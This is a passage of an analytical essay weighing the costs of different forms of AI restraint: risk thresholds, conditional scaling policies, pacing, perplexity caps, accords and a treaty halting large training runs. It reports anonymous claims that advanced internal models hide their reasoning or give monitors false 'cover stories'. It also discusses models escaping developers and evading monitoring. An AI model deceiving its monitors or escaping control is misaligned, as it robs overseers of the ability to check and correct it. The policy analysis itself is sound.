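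Häggström thinks developers should have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and fears that policymakers will take Bostrom's calculations literally.

In reply to Kulveit, Bostrom said that a surgeon can explain the trade-offs and still leave the decision to the patient. But the comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient risks only their own life, while a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including the lives of people who said no. Majority consent wouldn't completely solve this problem, and it raises a similar one about delay, since a healthy majority could vote to wait over the objections of a dying minority.

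Bostrom's averages also don't show who gains. He notes that the risk in his first model can stand for the share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone does. One critic replied that killing 97% of humanity to give the rest 1,400 years each would then be justified under the model, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out fairness, and that there may be moral reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance.

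The 1,400-year figure is doubtful, and Bostrom says he chose it somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose there is only a 5% chance that superintelligence extends life that far, and that otherwise people live as long as they would have anyway. The average is then 108 years. Without discounting, the threshold for launching rather than never launching is still 63%, because a small chance of an enormous benefit dominates the calculation. With a 3% discount rate, the threshold drops to about 4%. The same arithmetic applies if the treatment works but only 5% of people get it, except that the other 95% then bear the risk without benefiting.

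Bostrom agrees that people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence if they discovered effective treatments for ageing without it. Some of his critics suggest cryonics instead, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Carlsmith replies that even a 50% chance of revival would at most halve the background risk of death, and he thinks the real chance is well below 50%.

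Finally, the formulas treat extinction as the worst possible outcome. Some readers fear that the owners of an obedient superintelligence might permanently enslave everyone else. If some outcomes are worse than death, people should accept less risk than any of these thresholds allow.

### Waiting in order to learn

The break-even rule treats waiting as a way to make AI safer. People can also learn how dangerous AI is while they wait, which is valuable when they can't undo a mistake. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody could restore it and better information would arrive later. They showed that even someone with no aversion to risk should subtract something from the expected benefit of developing now, because development destroys the chance to act on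 that information. Economists call this amount the quasi-option value.

Suppose an AI system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous. Launching it is worth 100 if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, so launching now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Waiting a year loses a tenth of the value. If people learn nothing in that year, launching at the end of it is worth only 18, so they should launch now. But if a test during the year shows for certain whether the system is safe, they can launch it only if it is, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 = 72. The quasi-option value is therefore 72 − 18 = 54. Subtracting this from the 20 for launching now gives −34, which makes waiting look much better.

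The result depends on the quality of the test. Bostrom includes weaker tests in one of his models, where a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. People don't know the risk at first, so the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%, because people can launch systems that look safe sooner. Testing improves the overall result in every scenario, but never by more than about 4%.

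Arrow and Fisher's argument, often taken as a case for caution, also applies to the irreversible effects of delay. People who die while others wait for a test lose all their options. The argument still favours waiting when the alternative is a real chance of extinction, which would close every option for everybody. It gives little support to waiting once tests stop producing new information.

### Growth against extinction

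In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept to get richer. In his basic model, which leaves out any gains in lifespan, running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a fraction *g* each year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. Society chooses how many years to run it before stopping for good.

One more year of AI is worth *g* times a year's consumption. It costs δ times the value of a year of life. If *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, society should go on as long as

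*v* < *g*/δ.

Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, *g*/δ is 10, which is above *v*, so it is worth starting. But as people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop.

How long people should run AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should run it for 40 years, which carries a 33% chance of extinction but would make them about 55 times richer if they survived. If the benefit of extra money fades faster, at a rate that economists also consider realistic, they should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of about 4%. Nobody can observe how much people 55 times richer than today's Americans would value another dollar, so we can't tell from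 the model which answer is right.

Bostrom notes that when Jones allows for AI reducing death rates, the total risk worth accepting increases greatly. People who already live comfortably have little reason to risk their lives for more money, but they might do so for many more years of life. The case for moving quickly therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth.

Jones's basic model can't show whether to delay, because in it the yearly risk, δ, never falls, stopping is permanent, and nobody uses the time to make AI safer. If safety research could cut δ from 1% to 0.5%, *g*/δ would double to 20, and running AI for much longer would become worthwhile. Someone who expects such progress has a reason to wait for it even if, by Jones's rule, starting now is better than never starting.

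### Adopting AI gradually

Governments can also let people use AI in some industries before others. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), model a technology that raises productivity but might be dangerous. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that the technology is safe.

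Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Early use is risky and may be irreversible, and people can still get most of the benefits if they wait until they know more. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the gains in productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. People usually argue the opposite, that the promise of AI is a reason to hurry.

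In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they don't bear all the harm they might cause. A tax that treats every industry alike helps but generally isn't enough, because the potential damage differs between industries. A mistake by an AI system that writes advertisements does much less harm than one by a system that runs a power grid.

Gradual adoption works best when dangers show up while use is still limited, as fraud or faulty medical advice might. It offers much less protection against loss of control. A system that behaves well in a few harmless jobs may behave differently once it has more power, so years without an accident could increase people's confidence without reducing the risk. Limits on where companies may use AI also don't protect against a model that escapes from its developer before anyone has adopted it.

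## Which forms of restraint reduce these costs?

Only a government could phase AI in industry by industry. So far, companies have done most of the holding back, each deciding for itself. A company that holds back alone risks losing its place to a less careful rival, so the leading developers have made written promises that depend on what their rivals do.

### Promises with conditions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, originally tied safeguards to a model's abilities. If a model could help someone make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic would not release it or train it further without stronger protection against misuse and theft. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did, although a footnote in later versions let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of ability without equivalent protection.

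Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. But Anthropic (2026) concedes that the levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models existed by the time they ended. Meanwhile, the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness. One company alone might also be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

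The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. In an appendix, Anthropic lists two situations in which it would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so this is a commitment to burn a lead.
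- **Its rivals are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation people worry about most. The second promise is also easily voided. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong case for safety, the chance that all four can is only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each of them.

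OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 similarly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and it must publicly announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It allows the company's adoption of its protocols to depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

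These clauses let every company excuse itself by pointing to the others. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, says that an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same "never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

That may be too pessimistic, because conditional promises can also reinforce one another, as in the stag hunt. Much depends on what a company does when it can't tell how careful its rivals are, which will usually be the case because companies keep their best models secret. OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until it has evidence that a rival is being less careful. Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has evidence that its rivals are being careful or that it is in the lead, so without that evidence it carries on.

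If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' systems are dangerous anyway, it has to publish a comparison with those companies and describe what it has done to encourage regulation, which makes the excuse harder to use quietly. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must also approve the decision, but no regulator can block it.

### Keeping finished models inside

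OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra regardless of what its rivals were doing. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), the company cancelled the release on the eve of its developer conference in September. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, only weeks after the planned release date, so rivals had little time to take advantage of the delay.

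Holding back a release sacrifices little, partly because developers can still build and use the model, but the risks of doing so remain. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than those they have released. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Some people in the field want to keep future frontier models inside the companies, while others want to stop training new ones. Sources also said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false "cover story".

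The sources are anonymous, but nobody disputes the main point. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which the attack on Hugging Face had already shown.

A company that keeps its models internal avoids most displacement, because it continues training and gives rivals nothing to distil. Its own safety researchers can also study the model. Outsiders still get some of the benefits second-hand, for example when the company publishes research it did with the model. But other organisations can't use the model to repair their software, and outside researchers can't check the developer's claims about it.

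This arrangement also concentrates power. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes Sam Altman's warning that it could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. A company that always kept its best models to itself would be well placed to do that, even if its only motive was caution. Those models can also help build their successors, so the company's lead over everyone else could grow quickly.

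Some checks now apply before a model is released. Altman says OpenAI writes a "safety case", an argument that a system is safe enough, before any frontier trial-and-error training that it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of determining that it is using a model internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. These checks address the danger inside the company more directly than not selling the model does, but if they delay training, they also make displacement more likely.

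### Pacing and the race to the top

Amodei wants to slow training itself without stopping it, which he calls pacing. In September 2026 he proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees', much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. The other steps need agreement from others, and some kinds of coordination between competitors raise legal problems that only governments can solve.

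Amodei expects competition to help, through the race to the top. Careful practices attract good staff, and Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. Within months of the first version of Anthropic's policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and OpenAI later also agreed to embedded evaluators.

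Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on safety, which encourages its rivals to do both. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so spreading them does little to make up for the faster development. He also says that companies, to protect their trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

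In November Anthropic decided on its own to postpone the pretraining of its next flagship model, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, while smaller experiments continued. At the average pace since September 2024, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index. That was less than the gap between OpenAI and its closest rivals in May, so Anthropic probably lost little ground, though AI has since been advancing faster.

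Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training or will see it start. The best outside evidence is Anthropic's share prospectus, because a false statement there carries legal risk. The prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month in October. Anthropic also released its latest products that autumn, and it alone decides when the pause ends. A rival deciding whether to slow down in return would learn very little from a pause like this.

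### A waiting period for new models

Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for research into stronger models for 14 days after training it. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants a law that requires every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days if a model is significantly more powerful than the last, and that lets an agency extend the wait. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI.

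How much time this gains depends on how fast AI research is already going. Suppose that a new model doubles the speed of research compared with the old one, which researchers can go on using during the wait. If the next model would take 180 days to build with the new model's help, a 14-day wait loses a week, and a 90-day wait loses 45 days:

| Time to build the next model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
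|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 187 days | 225 days |
| 60 days | 67 days | 105 days |
| 30 days | 37 days | 60 days |

The same wait slows development proportionally more when research is faster. In the last row, researchers with the old model finish before the 90 days are over, so the wait doubles the time. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. A fourteen-day wait would do little unless AI progress becomes extremely fast.

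A law would prevent displacement between American companies, but not to foreign ones. If each 90-day wait sets American developers back 45 days and Chinese developers never wait, a seven-month lead lasts four generations of models. Amodei would therefore combine pacing with measures to hold China back. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in the Indian Express, lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. These measures could lengthen the American lead, but they could also make China less willing to join the agreement that is the last step of his plan.

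### What the law would require

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei has outlined for a federal law. Companies would also have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The law could slow the frontier as a whole by capping the computing power used to raise capabilities or by forbidding companies from passing certain capability levels without adequate safeguards. Amodei prefers the second method, with an agency setting the levels.

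Critics suspect a leading company of writing rules that suit itself. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a strategy of "regulatory capture". The suspicion grew in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI rules is public and many people in it distrust the industry. Still, audits and embedded evaluators would burden small developers more than large ones. A law that applied only to frontier developers would avoid some of that harm.

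Other critics think the plan does too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The displacement objection would apply fully to an American ban that no other country matched.

Amodei rejects even a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes AI can be made safe. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. That would remove only the objection about authoritarian states, so his answer would show how much of his position depends on China.

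### A limit on intelligence

Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman responded with their own proposal on 30 November. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they want evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They argue that people could be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. Shared limits would also keep careful companies from falling behind competitors. OpenAI says that suspending training in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether rivals were following comparable standards.

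Any such limit requires a way to measure intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments, and the mathematical model's to a choice among 2.1.

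Small changes in the measure have therefore come with large changes in ability. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until people can better understand and monitor what AI systems do. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify what developers must achieve before crossing the limit, how anyone would measure that, or who would check.

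Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's own figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that perplexity covers only pretraining. Developers then train a model by trial and error, which can make it far more capable without improving its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives the results for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

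| Model | Logarithm of perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the figure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to train more by trial and error, which can teach models to chase scores.

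Pachocki had acknowledged most of these weaknesses and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan's alternatives include tests of finished models, tests of how well they can evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI speeds up research. A combination of measurements would be harder to get around than any single one, but it would also give companies more to disagree about when someone claims that a rival has crossed the limit.

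### What governments have done

The US government has so far preferred voluntary safeguards to limits. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

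Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord doesn't require anyone to slow down, so it causes almost no displacement or delay, but it also gains no time for safety research. It could still be useful later, because outside auditors in every company would make it easier to check whether companies are keeping a promise to slow down.

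IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes Trump as saying of the competition with China, "You're going to have a winner and a loser". The competition he describes is close to the prisoner's dilemma. Yet during a Chinese state visit the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

A hotline between the US and China would not require either country to slow down, but it could help each believe the other's account of an accident. Since 2025, the Chinese government has called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which also would not limit training. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Neither government has made a commitment that would let the other pause safely.

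### A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft, goes much further than pacing. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, as well as research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, according to the draft.

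The treaty's limit on training is strict. It is 10^24 operations, a hundred times lower than the 10^26 at which California's definition of a frontier developer starts. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, so even a law that regulated individual models at California's threshold would not have covered most of them.

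Even a limit that low would not hold back capabilities for long without the ban on research. If methods keep improving at the pace Carlsmith uses, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^24 in about four and a half years. The treaty could lower the limit as methods improved, but cheating would become easier because a prohibited run would need fewer chips, which are much easier to hide. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a realistic figure for an Nvidia H100, a run of 10^26 operations occupies 100,000 chips for about a month, and a run of 10^24 occupies 1,000.

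The draft therefore requires even clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s to move to monitored sites. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the limit. Research is harder to check because it can involve only a few people thinking and running small experiments. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Safety researchers might also fear breaking the rules by accident.

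A country that refuses to join an agreement to hold back is a serious problem if it has many chips, and less of one if it has to import them, because the members could withhold new ones. A country that already had thousands could keep developing the capability, perhaps in secret. The members might eventually have to choose between letting it succeed and using force, which could start a war. A company or country that holds back on its own doesn't take on that risk.

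Under joint restraint, defenders don't fall behind attackers if everyone obeys the treaty, because attackers lack new tools as well. But defences against natural disease still arrive later. Researchers could keep studying existing models, which matters if, as Amodei thinks, there is still a great deal to learn from them.

### Who would hold the off switch?

Somebody has to decide which chips may run and when the halt ends. Carlsmith's worry about concentrated power applies less to a treaty that stops all its members equally, since the officials running it have less to gain. But they would still have detailed knowledge of the world's computing, and the strongest members could use inspections to spy on the others or prolong a halt that suited them.

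Amodei's plan begins with democracies. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that this is too narrow for dangers on the scale he describes. It recommends that a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations involved, have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. It also recommends that verification draw on decades of arms control between countries that distrusted each other. A wider body would have less reason to serve one country's interests, but it would be slower to act and easier for a member to obstruct.

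Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested a technical safeguard against favouritism in January 2025. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received new digital signatures every week from all three of a set of international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not switch off one country's chips while keeping another's running. However, any one body could stop all the chips by refusing to sign. Buterin hoped such a system could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

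### Building defences first

Restraint can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. If people will eventually invent both an engineered virus and a vaccine against it, inventing the vaccine first is much safer.

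Buterin's version is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he introduced in November 2023. He mainly emphasizes speeding up protection, and prefers kinds that don't give a central authority more power. His examples include better indoor air filters and more secure software. Clean indoor air protects people from a new virus whoever made it, and doesn't require anyone to monitor biologists.

This approach loses little defensive use and causes little displacement. If a rival copies an air filter, everyone is better off. Better defences also make other kinds of restraint less harmful. In the earlier example of an AI risk that fell by a quarter each year, the best wait for civilisation was about 14 years. If better defences halved the background risk to 0.05% a year, the best wait would be about 17 years.

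With AI, it is hard to develop defensive capabilities before offensive ones, because a model that finds software flaws for defenders could also help attackers. But a developer can give defenders the model first, as trusted access aims to do, or put more effort into writing and installing patches. Defences against viruses and hackers do little against a superintelligent system that people have already lost control of. For that danger, alignment and monitoring have to come first, and nobody knows how much of that work can be done without more capable models.

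### Preparing now to stop later

Governments could also build the means to slow AI without slowing it yet. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* describes a similar proposal from June 2026, in which Anthropic asked developers to create a way to slow or pause together if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage. The more than 1,300 signatories of the later letter also didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

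In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue for preparation. They consider it plausible that companies are close to fully automating AI research, and that this would carry serious risks. Because they are uncertain, they favour steps that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. They also think good preparation might eventually let AI advance faster and spread more widely than it does today.

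The main advantage of preparing early is that the tools for restraint can be ready when they are needed. Suppose that a reliable system for tracking chips takes three years to build, and that governments recognise the danger one year before it becomes critical. If they start building then, the system will be two years late. If they start two years earlier, it will be ready just in time. Starting early costs some money and takes away some of the chip owners' privacy, but it delays hardly any of AI's benefits and gives rivals no chance to get ahead.

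Preparation can also become an excuse for never stopping. A company that supports a future brake can keep accelerating in the meantime and find new reasons each year to think the moment has not come. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger the brake would help, but Anthropic found that its own trigger levels were too ambiguous to persuade others. The opposite danger is that a government might use such a brake to hurt a competitor or protect a favoured company.

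The table compares these designs by their likely costs. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence and arguments above, because nobody has measured most of these costs.

| Design | Displacement | Lost defensive use | Lost safety learning | Delayed benefits | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Low | Low | Low | Low | Rarely applies in a close race |
| Finished model kept internal | Low | High outside the company | Low inside, high outside | Moderate | Internal accidents and concentrated power |
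| Trusted access | Low | Low for vetted users, higher for others | Low | Moderate | Companies choose whom to protect |
| One company delays training | High if the delay outlasts its lead | Low if short | Low if short | Low if short | Outsiders can't easily check it |
| National speed limits | Low at home, moderate abroad | Low to moderate | Low if safety work is exempt | Moderate | Rules that may favour large companies |
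| Treaty halting larger training runs | Low while it holds | Moderate, since attackers lack new tools too | Moderate | High | Intrusive inspections, conflict with hold-outs and concentrated power |
| Defence-first development | Low | None, since it speeds up defence | Low | Low | Little protection once people lose control of AI |
| Preparing to stop later | None until used | None until used | None until used | None until used | A brake that people might misuse or never apply |
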